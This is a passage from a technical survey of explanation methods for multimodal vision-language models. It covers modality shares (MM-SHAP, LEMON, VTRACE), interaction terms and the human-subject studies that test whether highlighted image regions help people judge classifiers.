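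Agarwal makes three demands of a multimodal explanation:

- If blanking out a modality changes the model's output a lot, the explanation for that modality must change too.
- Keeping only the highlighted parts of a modality should preserve the output, and removing them should change it substantially.
- A small change to one modality should cause only small changes in the explanations, including those for the other modalities.

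The second demand resembles the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests for images. The formal version of the first demand allows a constant error of any size, so any explanation could satisfy it if the score has fixed limits, as a probability does. Agarwal argues for such tests with illustrations but does not compare explanation methods, so the paper does not show which methods would pass.

Separate explanations of the image and text miss more for some models and tasks than for others. When Hessel and Lee removed the interactions between image and text from LXMERT's scores on VQA 2.0, its accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5%. Always giving the most common answer would have had an accuracy of 23.4%. Separate explanations of LXMERT's answers therefore omit interactions that much of its accuracy depends on.

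However, on six of the seven tasks they took from social media, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet or the popularity of a Reddit post, removing the interactions from the best model made almost no difference to its performance. The model and its simplified version chose the same label in over 95% of cases on average, about as often as two versions of the same model trained from different random starting points.

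This doesn't prove that the models had no interactions, because a sum of separate image and text scores can reproduce many decisions that depend on a combination of the two. For example, a model could give one point for visible glass and one for a question about materials, and answer "glass" only if the total exceeds 1.5. Hessel and Lee show that such sums can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible rules based on one yes-or-no fact from the picture and one from the text. The two exceptions depend only on whether the facts are the same or different.

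Interactions are harder to avoid with CLIP because its score multiplies the image and text embeddings. For this reason, *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) describes integrated gradients as not applicable to such models, and uses a generalised version that scores each pair of a word and an image patch. One could still keep the text fixed and explain the image, as LIME does, but the explanation would hold only for that text.

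Baniecki and colleagues take an approach closer to LIME. They mask patches and words together and fit a surrogate with an extra term for every pair of units:

estimate = e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

The sums run over the units and the pairs of units that the mask keeps. For the invented models, the term pairing the table in the image with the word "table" would be 0 in model A and 2 in model B, so the two models now get different explanations. In experiments on two standard image collections, explanations with pairwise terms did better than those with only single-unit terms.

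A picture with 196 patches and a text with 30 word pieces have 25,425 pairs of units, far more than anyone can read, and estimating their effects requires many masked inputs. Baniecki and colleagues therefore consider either the 2,556 pairs among the 72 most important units or the 5,880 pairs that join a patch to a word piece. Because CLIP encodes pictures and texts separately, they also compare every masked picture with every masked text, so 100 of each give 10,000 scores.

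A pairwise term has no direction. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) add one by measuring how much one unit changes the value that an explanation gives to another. In model B, the table adds 2 to the score when the word is present and nothing when the word is missing, so the table's value would come entirely from the word, whereas in model A none of it would. Baniecki et al. apply the idea to a CLIP-type model to show how pairs of words, such as "black" and "dog", jointly change which image patches match the text.

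Even pairwise terms don't distinguish every way two inputs can combine. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) separates information that both modalities provide from information that emerges only when the model has both. DIME puts both kinds of information in the same interaction term. If either the picture or the text is enough for the answer, the interaction tends to be negative, because the second input adds less than it would by itself. If the model needs both, the interaction tends to be positive. When a picture contains some evidence of each kind, their effects can cancel, so an interaction near zero doesn't show that the model treated picture and text separately.

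## How much did the image count, and how much the text?

A vision-language model can answer many questions about a photograph without using it. If "two" is the most common answer to "How many...?" questions in the training data, a model that always answers "two" will often be right. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, use the term unimodal collapse for a model that takes two inputs but behaves as if it had only one. A share for each modality, such as 90% text and 10% image, would expose the problem. Adding up LIME's coefficients separately for the image regions and for the words does not give these shares, because the two totals are not comparable.

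### Why the coefficients don't add up to a share

If the signed coefficients are added, positive and negative ones cancel, so an image could affect the score strongly and still have a total of zero. Absolute values avoid this, but their total grows with the number of units. Suppose a model ignores the image, one of the question's eight words has a coefficient of 0.60, and interactions between words leave the surrogate's estimates off by about 0.2. With 1,000 masks, an irrelevant unit then has an average absolute coefficient of about 0.01 by chance. Sixty irrelevant superpixels add up to 0.61 and the eight words to 0.67, so the image gets 48% of the total even though the model ignores it.

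Cutting the same photograph into more superpixels can also lower the image's share, because the coefficients can add up to a smaller total. In the earlier shape detector, they add up to 1 for a shape inside one superpixel, but to only 0.31 for a shape that spans five.

The colour used to fill hidden superpixels affects the image's total but not the text's, because LIME deletes words instead of replacing them. Filling them with black instead of each superpixel's mean colour might give the same photograph a much larger total.

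Separate runs on the image and the text also use different scales, because the software draws their masks differently. Each run keeps the other input complete, so both can count the same effect. In model B from the previous section, the coefficients for the table in the image and the word "table" add up to 4, but hiding both lowers the score by only 2.

### Dividing the score among the units

A common alternative is to remove a whole modality and measure how far the model's accuracy falls. On VQA 2.0, LXMERT's accuracy is 72.5% with both inputs, 31% without the image and 8% without the question. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these figures reflect the task more than the model, because the question at least reveals what type of answer to give. Accuracy also doesn't show when the model used the image but misread it, since the answer is wrong with or without the image.

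They use Shapley values instead, which come from game theory and divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are the units and the winnings are the target score. One starts from a fully masked input and restores the units one at a time. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that unit returns, over all possible orders:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S) ]

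The sum runs over every set S of units that doesn't contain j. |S| is the number of units in the set, n is the total number of units, and val(S) is the score when the mask keeps only S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the units in S return before j. The formula printed in *MM-SHAP* lacks a factor of 1/n, which would make every value n times too large but wouldn't change the shares.

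An invented example has three units: the table in the photograph and the words "table" and "made" in the question. The score for "glass" is 1 if the table is visible and rises to 4 if both words are also present.

| Order of return | Table in picture adds | "table" adds | "made" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, "table", "made" | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Picture, "made", "table" | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| "table", picture, "made" | 1 | 0 | 3 |
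| "made", picture, "table" | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| "table", "made", picture | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| "made", "table", picture | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The three values add up to 4, the difference between the complete input's score and the fully masked input's. Shapley values always add up to this difference. A unit that never changes the score gets zero, and two units that always contribute equally get the same value.

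LIME's linear surrogate can produce the same numbers if the masks get different weights. Kernel SHAP, a widely used way to calculate Shapley values, gives a mask that keeps s of the n units the weight

(n − 1) / ( C(n, s) · s · (n − s) )

where C(n, s) is the number of masks that keep s units. The weight is infinite for the complete and the fully masked input, so the surrogate has to match both exactly. With ten units, a mask that keeps one or nine counts 70 times as much as a mask that keeps five. LIME's proximity weight, by contrast, only ever falls as more units disappear.

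In the three-unit example, the other six masks happen to get equal weights, and the fit gives 2, 1 and 1 again. LIME with equal weights for all eight masks would give 1.75, 0.75 and 0.75, which add up to 3.25 instead of 4. The gap widens when more units depend on one another. For the shape that spans eight superpixels, LIME's coefficients add up to only 0.06, while the Shapley values are 1/8 each and add up to 1.

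### Shares from Shapley values

MM-SHAP adds up the absolute Shapley values of the text units and of the image units, and divides each total by the sum of both:

text share = Σ |φ| over text / ( Σ |φ| over text + Σ |φ| over image )

In the example, the text and the image each get 50%. Hiding the table removes all 4 points and hiding both words removes 3, so the image's 50% share doesn't mean that half the score would remain without it.

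The image's share still depends on how the user divides the input. If the question were a single unit, the image would have a Shapley value of 2.5 and the question 1.5, so the image's share would rise from 50% to 62.5%. The model would be the same, but the 3 points that need all the units would be split two ways instead of three.

Parcalabescu and Frank reduce this problem by matching the number of image patches to the length of the text, which gives 16 patches for most of their examples. They mask a patch by setting its pixels to zero and a piece of text by replacing it with the model's placeholder for a missing word. For an input with p patches and pieces of text in total, they score only 2p + 1 random masks, so an input with 40 needs 81 masks. On one graphics card, this took 2 seconds for ALBEF, 3 for CLIP and 15 for LXMERT, whose object detector slows it down.

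The table shows the text's average share of the influence on the models' judgments of whether a caption matched a picture. The first two columns use 1,500 pictures from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The last column uses the correct captions from VALSE, a set of tests on details such as number and position.

| Model | Correct caption | Random caption | VALSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.3% | 52.9% | 50.7% |
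| LXMERT | 35.5% | 62.8% | 41.9% |
| ALBEF, tuned to retrieve images | 63.4% | 54.3% | 60.9% |
| ALBEF, tuned to answer questions | 64.1% | 62.8% | 62.4% |

Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether vision-language models rely more on text or on images. In these results, the balance varies between models and, for a single model, with the input. LXMERT's text share nearly doubles when the caption doesn't fit the picture, and it is 51.5% on questions from VQA 2.0. Shares also vary between individual examples, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points.

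A share measures how much a model relies on each input, not how well it uses them. On one VALSE counting test, LXMERT preferred the correct caption to a false one in 69.2% of cases. On a harder version, designed to catch models that favour small numbers, it did so in only 42.6%, but its text share barely moved, from 47.3% to 46.4%. A model can therefore have a balanced share and still do worse than guessing. Parcalabescu and Frank regard the share's stability as an advantage because it separates reliance from success.

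The small number of masks is another weakness. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that sampling errors average out over a dataset. This is true of signed values, but taking absolute values makes every error positive, which pulls each modality's share towards its share of the patches and words. When there are about as many patches as words, that share is close to 50%, the same as for a balanced model. They report that the number of masks has very little effect on dataset averages, which suggests that the bias in those averages is small. It could be larger for a single example, and they used ten times as many masks for their individual illustrations.

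Amit and colleagues object that MM-SHAP discards the direction of each effect and hides interactions, and that its results depend on the masking. Their measure avoids masks by using the model's embeddings of the text, image and output over a whole dataset. A modality's share is the information that only it provides about the output, divided by the total for both modalities. On VQA data, the text's share was 59.2% for the model LLaVA-1.5 and 55.5% for BLIP.

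This measure requires access to the model's internals and doesn't explain individual predictions. Its shares also leave out interactions. In one of the artificial tests, the output is 1 only when two yes-or-no inputs differ. Neither input is informative alone, so both shares would be zero divided by zero, even though the output depends entirely on the inputs. MM-SHAP would divide the effect between them.

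### One surrogate for both inputs

LEMON is closer to LIME. It masks superpixels and words together, as MusicLIME does with sound and lyrics, and fits one linear surrogate to the scores. It differs from LIME in its proximity weights and penalty, which both depend on each unit's modality.

For each modality m, LEMON calculates dₘ, the fraction of its units that the mask hides. It combines these fractions into one distance and converts the distance to a weight:

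D = Σ αₘ · dₘ / IQRₘ

π = exp( −D² / σ² )

IQRₘ is the width of the range that contains the middle half of the dₘ values across all masks. The αₘ are equal by default, and σ is the median of D, so a mask with the median D always has a weight of 0.37.

For a photograph with 60 superpixels and a question with eight words, a distance that treated all 68 units alike would rate a mask that deletes the whole question as only 12% different from the original. LEMON's dₘ for the text is 1 for this mask, but dividing by the IQR offsets part of that correction. If each unit has a 50% chance of being masked, the IQR is about 0.25 for the words and 0.10 for the superpixels. Deleting the entire question then adds 4 to the sum before the αₘ apply, while hiding half of the superpixels adds 5.

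Qin and colleagues fit the surrogate by minimising

(1/2N) Σ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − β·zᵢ)² + λ(1 − ρ) Σ τₘ‖βₘ‖₂ + λρ‖β‖₁

The first term is the weighted squared error over N masks, as in LIME. The Lasso penalty, ‖β‖₁, can set individual coefficients to zero. The norm ‖βₘ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients in modality m, and penalizing it can set all of that modality's coefficients to zero at once. λ controls the overall strength of the penalty, and ρ divides it between individual units and whole modalities. τₘ grows with the square root of the number of units in the modality, with a further correction for units that the masks rarely switch.

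The group penalty helps remove chance effects in a large modality, but it also penalizes a lone important region there more heavily. Qin and colleagues set ρ to 0.9 for their tests on questions. At that value, leaving aside the further correction, a single region with coefficient c among 60 superpixels adds 1.67λc to the penalty, while a single word with the same coefficient among eight words adds 1.18λc. Evidence concentrated in one region is therefore more likely to disappear from the explanation than equally strong evidence in one word.

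LEMON again computes each modality's share by summing the absolute values of its coefficients and dividing by the total for all modalities. But it ranks modalities by the L2 norm of their coefficients, ‖βₘ‖₂, which can give a different result. If one image region has a coefficient of 2 and four words have coefficients of 1 each, the image's share is 33%, but image and text tie in the ranking because both norms are 2.

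### LEMON against DIME and MM-SHAP

In a February 2026 preprint, Qin and colleagues compared LEMON with DIME and MM-SHAP on VQA 2.0. LEMON and DIME used the same superpixels and 800 masks, while MM-SHAP used the settings its authors recommend. The deletion score is the AOPC for removing regions and words in a single order of importance. Each score appears with its standard deviation across questions.

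| Model | Method | Deletion score (higher is better) | Agreement between runs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | DIME | 1.279 ± 2.859 | 0.920 | 61.3 |
| CLIP | LEMON | 1.099 ± 2.838 | 0.679 | 7.5 |
| CLIP | MM-SHAP | 0.757 ± 2.533 | 0.716 | 9.8 |
| LXMERT | DIME | 1.412 ± 0.652 | 0.554 | 42.6 |
| LXMERT | LEMON | 1.373 ± 0.392 | 0.602 | 20.6 |
| LXMERT | MM-SHAP | 0.991 ± 0.483 | 0.688 | 30.7 |

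On CLIP, the spread between questions is more than five times the largest difference between methods, so the averages don't reliably show which method would do best on a given question. LEMON was the fastest on both models, but on CLIP it was less stable than DIME. Ordinary LIME, applied to one modality at a time, was the most stable of the three, with correlations of 0.985 for the image and 0.953 for the text. Qin and colleagues attribute LEMON's variation partly to its sparse surrogate. When two units have similar effects on the score, a small change in the sample can determine which one keeps a coefficient.

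The published model-call counts are harder to accept. LEMON should need 800 masked inputs per explanation, but Qin and colleagues report an average of 2,714 calls for CLIP and 5,126 for LXMERT without explaining the difference. The standard deviation is 57% of the mean for both. A counter that wasn't reset between questions would produce this ratio, because it would record c calls after the first question, 2c after the second, and so on.

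The figures fit a run of about 200 questions in which LEMON added 27 calls per question for CLIP and 51 for LXMERT. Since 800 masks make 25 batches of 32, the counter probably recorded batches instead of single inputs. The counts for DIME and MM-SHAP have almost the same ratio. The same correction lowers DIME's count for LXMERT from about 264,000 calls per explanation to about 2,600.

This reconstruction is an inference from the averages, but it casts doubt on the claim that LEMON needs 35 to 67 times fewer calls than the other two methods. The comparison may count each LEMON batch as one call while counting the other methods' calls individually. Running times don't depend on how calls are counted, and by that measure LEMON is 1.3 to 8 times as fast.

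If there were about 200 questions, the standard error of each average on CLIP is roughly 0.2, so LEMON's deficit of 0.18 against DIME could be due to chance. On LXMERT the standard errors are below 0.05, so LEMON's lead of 0.38 over MM-SHAP is clear, though its deficit of 0.04 against DIME could also be due to chance.

### X-rays, notes and vital signs

Qin and colleagues also applied LEMON to CaMCheX, a model for detecting abnormalities in chest X-rays. In this test, the model received one frontal X-ray, the accompanying clinical notes, and vital signs such as temperature and heart rate. They evaluated 24 pairs of a patient study and a finding, each with a predicted probability of at least 0.7 and an area that a radiologist had marked with high certainty.

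| Finding | Cases | Image | Text | Vital signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 11 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 5 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Collapsed lung tissue | 5 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| All 24 cases | 24 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The remaining three cases are of edema, fluid in the lungs. The averages imply that the image's share in these cases was roughly a quarter and the text's two thirds. In one case, the model gave edema a probability of 0.977, and the clinical notes already contained the word. LEMON gave "edema" a coefficient of 29.66, while the next word had 0.18. A doctor expecting an independent reading of the X-ray would want to know this, but the overall text share of 0.26 does not show it.

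The radiologists' marks can only be used to check the image regions. In the median case, the eight highest-ranked superpixels covered 97% of the marked area, but only 41% of their weight fell inside it. Nobody knows how much the image and the text each truly contribute to CaMCheX's predictions, so the 68% share for the image has no independent confirmation.

### Scoring a written answer

A model that writes its answers chooses one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If LIME hid a region and asked for a new answer, the wording might change completely, and there would be no common number to compare. The usual solution is to keep the original answer and calculate how likely the model would have been to write it from the masked input:

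log P(answer) = Σ log p(yₜ | image, prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the answer, and its probability depends on the image, the prompt and the earlier tokens. Suppose a model answers "brown dog" and gives the two words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, so the answer has a probability of 0.40. If hiding the dog lowers them to 0.4 and 0.1, the answer's probability falls to 0.04. To avoid penalising long answers, one can take the exponential of the average log-probability, which gives 0.63 before hiding the dog and 0.20 after.

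Using this as LIME's target score takes a lot of computation because the model has to process the picture, the prompt and the whole answer again for every mask. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, and the models have billions of parameters. Finer units also require more masks. At the earlier rate of almost 17 masks per superpixel, a picture cut into 176 patches would need over 2,900. Generating a new answer for each mask would take even longer, since the model produces one token per step.

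Keeping the answer fixed can also hide the image's influence. Suppose a model writes that a table is transparent and then concludes that it is made of glass. Because "glass" follows easily from "transparent", hiding the table in the image may barely change the probability of "glass", even though the table led the model to write "transparent". Scoring the whole response instead of only the final word includes the effect on "transparent".

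### When text outranks the image

In *Tracing the Evidence* (September 2026), Yuan, Wang and colleagues found that existing methods rank image patches too low when ranking them together with words. In one case the model correctly counted two dogs, but two of the methods included no image patch among their ten highest-ranked tokens. Much of the ranking consisted of option letters, punctuation and words from the question.

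Their own method, VTRACE, is not based on a surrogate. It uses the model's attention weights and value vectors (the content that each token passes on to later ones) to build a table W of how much each token contributes to each later token. An image patch can affect the answer directly or through the model's written reasoning. If a patch contributes 0.5 to "badge" and "badge" contributes 0.4 to the answer, this path counts for 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.20. VTRACE adds up all the paths of every length:

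R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix, and γ sets the weight given to longer paths. The series is finite because tokens can only affect later tokens. In an example about an officer's cap, the relevant patch ranked 164th of 176 by direct contribution, 51st by its strongest path, and 2nd when all paths were counted.

The last step is much closer to LIME. It blanks out the image, the prompt, and then both, and records how far each change lowers the log-probability of the original response. With D for these three drops, the image's contribution is its Shapley value in a game with only two players:

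φ(image) = ½ · ( D(image) + D(both) − D(text) )

VTRACE then rescales the scores of all image patches so that the image's total has the right proportion to the text's. In the earlier three-unit example, the formula gives the image 2.5 of 4 points, or 62.5%. A LIME user could use this step without access to a model's internals, and it takes only three extra queries. Because each modality is a single unit, the result doesn't depend on the number of superpixels or words, though it still depends on the fill.

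Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six sets of visual reasoning questions, using the model Qwen3-VL-8B. When image patches and words were ranked together, VTRACE improved on the strongest of the seven by 7.1% on insertion and 18.0% on deletion, averaged over the six sets. The researchers also removed parts of VTRACE to see what each contributed.

| Version | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
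|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without rescaling the image | 0.602 | 0.200 |
| Without indirect paths | 0.470 | 0.273 |

Most of the improvement comes from the indirect paths, which require access to the model's internals. Rescaling the image helps only slightly. Some improvement is expected, because the rescaling and the test use nearly the same measurement of how removing inputs changes the likelihood of the original response.

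Neither LIME nor LEMON was among the seven rival methods. ReAGent, the only one that works purely by altering the input, had the lowest insertion score for joint rankings on all six sets. But ReAGent replaces tokens with plausible alternatives and doesn't fit a surrogate model, so its poor result doesn't show how LIME would have done.

### A small set of regions

In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (July 2026), Gu, Wang and colleagues present TRACE, a method that returns a small set of image regions instead of a score for every region. TRACE, which is unrelated to VTRACE, uses superpixels and needs only the model's scores. For a written answer, it uses the probability of the answer's token as the target score and keeps the prompt fixed, so it doesn't measure how much the prompt contributed.

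TRACE draws masks that each keep exactly k regions, scores them, and selects the best ones. In the next round, it is more likely to keep regions that appear often in those masks. After several rounds, it returns the highest-scoring mask found. TRACE uses the same kind of masks and queries as LIME but fits no linear surrogate, so it can find regions that matter only together. In the shape detector, for example, it could return all five superpixels as a set. The user has to choose k in advance, and the search may miss the best set.

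Gu and colleagues tested whether such masks could correct errors on RePOPE, where models answer whether an object is in a picture. They showed the model only the regions in the mask and checked whether its answer became correct.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 255 of 270 (94%) | 288 of 300 (96%) |
| CoPAIR (combines larger groups of regions) | 228 of 270 (84%) | 248 of 300 (83%) |
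| IGOS++ (uses gradients) | 196 of 270 (73%) | 211 of 300 (70%) |

TRACE took 16 seconds per case on the first model and 22 on the second. It can also provide the starting point for a slower search that ranks every region, but this helps only slightly. On POPE, an earlier version of the same questions, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average insertion score from 0.931 to 0.935.

The high repair rates don't prove that the selected regions are what a model should have used. If a model wrongly reports a dog, hiding most of the picture may be enough to make it answer "no", whichever regions remain. Random masks with the same number of regions would show how often this happens, but the main comparison includes only other explanation methods.

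## Do highlighted regions help people judge a model?

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted LIME to help people decide whether to trust a prediction or a model. Even a faithful and repeatable explanation fails at this if readers draw the wrong conclusion from it, so testing whether LIME helps requires experiments with people. The best-known experiment uses images of huskies and wolves.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

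Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies by training a logistic regression on the output of an early layer of Inception. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

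The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were on pictures of a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten predictions with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers independently and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent.

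| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. The published totals don't show how many students changed their minds in each direction, so the probability of getting these results by chance can only be given as a range. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of a shift this lopsided would be between 0.02% and 0.24% for the mention of snow, and between 1.6% and 9% for trust. The students' better grasp of the flaw is therefore hard to attribute to chance, while the drop in trust is less certain.

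The study also had no control group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Both mistakes suggested that the model relied on snow, and 12 students had already thought of this, so some of the others might have noticed it on a second look. Nor did the study include a reliable classifier for comparison, so it can't show whether explanations help people recognise a bad model or make them suspicious of any model. The planted flaw was also easy to see, because snow is separate from the animal in the picture and anyone can name it.

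### Crowd workers and newsgroup posts

Two larger experiments used the newsgroup classifier and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. In the first, the workers chose whether the original classifier or a version trained without many of the misleading words would do better in the real world. The retrained version was less accurate on held-out posts but more accurate on new web pages (69.0% against 57.3%), so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse classifier.

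Each worker saw six posts, with up to six important words for each classifier shown side by side. The words came from either LIME or a method that removes words one by one, and the posts were either random or a varied set picked to cover the important words, which made four settings with 100 workers each. Workers were good at finding the better classifier in every setting. They did better with LIME than with the other method, and much better with the varied set than with random posts. But no group read the posts without highlighted words, so the experiment doesn't show how much the highlights helped beyond the text itself.

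In the second experiment, workers tried to improve the worse classifier. Ten people each saw ten posts with ten important words per post and marked the words they would delete. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier once for each person, showed each new version to five more workers, and repeated the process. After three rounds, they had 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose on average, although the workers didn't know the web pages existed. The three rounds together took just under 11 minutes of a worker's time. With the varied set of posts, workers deleted an average of 200 words, and at least half of the workers had marked 174 of them.

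Highlighted words are easier to judge than highlighted image regions. A worker who sees "Posting" knows at once that it has nothing to do with atheism and can delete it with one click. A highlighted patch of fur has no label, so the reader has to guess whether its colour, texture or outline affected the prediction.

### The husky test with separate groups

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the husky experiment with a stricter design. They again biased an Inception-based classifier, but measured understanding instead of trust. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without any explanations. The classifier got half of the pictures wrong, so participants could not predict its answers just by telling wolves from huskies.

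Each person was in one of eight groups. One group studied the pictures without explanations. Another saw maps of whatever stands out in the picture, computed without the classifier, to check whether any highlight at all makes people look harder. The other six groups each saw maps from a different explanation method. Colin and colleagues ran the same test on two other tasks, telling two plant families apart by their leaves and telling kit foxes from red foxes. About 240 people took part in each task, or 30 per group. The table averages the three tests and leaves out one method, which did not significantly help on any task.

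| What people saw while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |

When telling huskies from wolves, people shown Grad-CAM, Occlusion or SmoothGrad explanations did better than the group without explanations, by more than chance would explain. The same was true of SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and the plain gradient on the leaves task. No method helped on the fox task. The unrelated maps gave no clear benefit on any task, so it is unlikely that the gains came from closer attention alone.

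These results support the original study's main finding, that highlights can reveal a classifier's reliance on snow. LIME was not among the six methods. The most similar, occlusion, also hides parts of the picture and records the score, and it raised accuracy by 13 percentage points.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image the network uses but not what it responds to there. If the network tells two kinds of fox apart by their ears, a highlight on the ears doesn't show whether their length or their shape matters. Consistent with this, explanations helped less when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked alike. Scores on the deletion test did not predict which methods helped people, and the relation may even have been slightly negative.

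### LIME against other maps

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) tested LIME with 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Each participant saw maps from only one method: LIME, Grad-CAM, or guided backpropagation, whose maps look like outlines of edges. Among other tasks, they used the maps to estimate the classifier's accuracy.

The three groups did not differ in how much they trusted the classifier or how satisfied they were with the explanations. Grad-CAM helped people's performance most, while guided backpropagation had the best mathematical scores. The method that scores best on tests such as deletion may therefore not be the most useful to a reader.

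The study had no group without maps, so it can't show whether LIME helped at all. It also found no difference in trust, but it may have been too small to detect one. Kares and colleagues calculated that 174 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a small to medium effect (f = 0.175). By the standard calculation for three groups, that would take more than 300 people, and with 166 the chance is only about 50%.

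Earlier comparisons that Kares and colleagues review give LIME little support. One found similar accuracy with LIME and Grad-CAM, but it had only 20 participants, who made five predictions per condition. In another, a game, people did better with Grad-CAM. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, clinicians and radiologists compared the two methods on chest images and, according to Kares and colleagues, tended to prefer Grad-CAM.

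### Catching wrong answers

People who use a classifier at work mostly need to know whether its prediction is right. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) examined whether four kinds of image explanation, including Grad-CAM but not LIME, help people judge this. It ran 19 studies of 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation map and judged whether it was correct.

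| Pictures | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |

Bayes' rule shows how little a reader learns from such a judgement. Suppose a network is right 80% of the time and a reader finds its explanation of a bird convincing. The probability that the prediction is correct is then

0.8 · 0.724 / (0.8 · 0.724 + 0.2 · 0.672) = 0.81

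An unconvincing explanation lowers it to 0.77. With the ImageNet figures, the two values are 0.84 and 0.72, which is more useful but still far from a reliable warning.

Kim and colleagues describe people's readiness to believe wrong predictions as confirmation bias. However, they had no group that judged predictions without maps, so people may tend to believe a classifier even without an explanation. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to *HIVE*'s fine-grained ratings because people differ in how they put numbers on vague ideas, though most of the criticism concerns methods that compare a picture with stored examples.

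In a second task, participants saw a picture with a map for each of four possible classes, with the class names hidden, and picked the class they thought was correct. For birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. When asked to pick the class the network had chosen, they succeeded 69.2% of the time when it was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. The maps helped participants identify the network's choice somewhat but were of almost no help in judging whether that choice was a mistake.

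Later medical studies compare a prediction alone with a prediction plus an explanation, which *HIVE* does not. They don't test LIME, and their results are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, found that doctors generally rate heatmaps well. In one of the more rigorous studies it covers, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad maps. Of the decisions that doctors changed because of an explanation, 31% got worse.

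Dermatologists gained more in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), where 76 of them averaged 79.9% balanced accuracy with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well. Individually, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

A good explanation should make people more confident in right predictions and less confident in wrong ones. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) tested this on diagnoses of genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. After a wrong prediction, average confidence fell by 0.154 with maps and by 0.056 without them. After a correct prediction, it rose by 0.409 with maps and by 0.296 without them. Both differences favor the maps, but the standard errors were large, and the paper recommends checking the effect with more participants.

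The clinical result closest to the husky study is less encouraging. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) cites a randomised study in which clinicians worked with a systematically biased model, and showing them explanations did not offset the harm the model caused. The graduate students in the husky study had a strong hint that something might be wrong, because the experimenters asked them twice whether they trusted the algorithm. A doctor trying to diagnose a patient may never consider what the model has learned.

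### Why a plausible highlight persuades

Over-trust means relying on a model more than its accuracy justifies. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people made predictions from census or student data, rather than images, with an AI's help. Those who read a neutral explanation followed the AI more often than those who saw only its prediction (p = 0.03), but the type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.44). If highlights had a similar effect, people would defer to the model more without getting better at telling when they should.

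Highlights are easy to believe because they usually fall on something relevant. LIME marked the fretboard as the evidence for the wrong label, "electric guitar", but the same highlight would have looked just as sensible for the correct label, "acoustic guitar".

Readers also supply their own reason why a highlighted region mattered, as LIME's creators did when they compared the frog's hands to billiard balls. Once readers have a reason that fits, the highlight feels like evidence for it, even though LIME never tested that reason. This habit helped the students in the husky study because the obvious reading of the highlighted snow happened to be correct.

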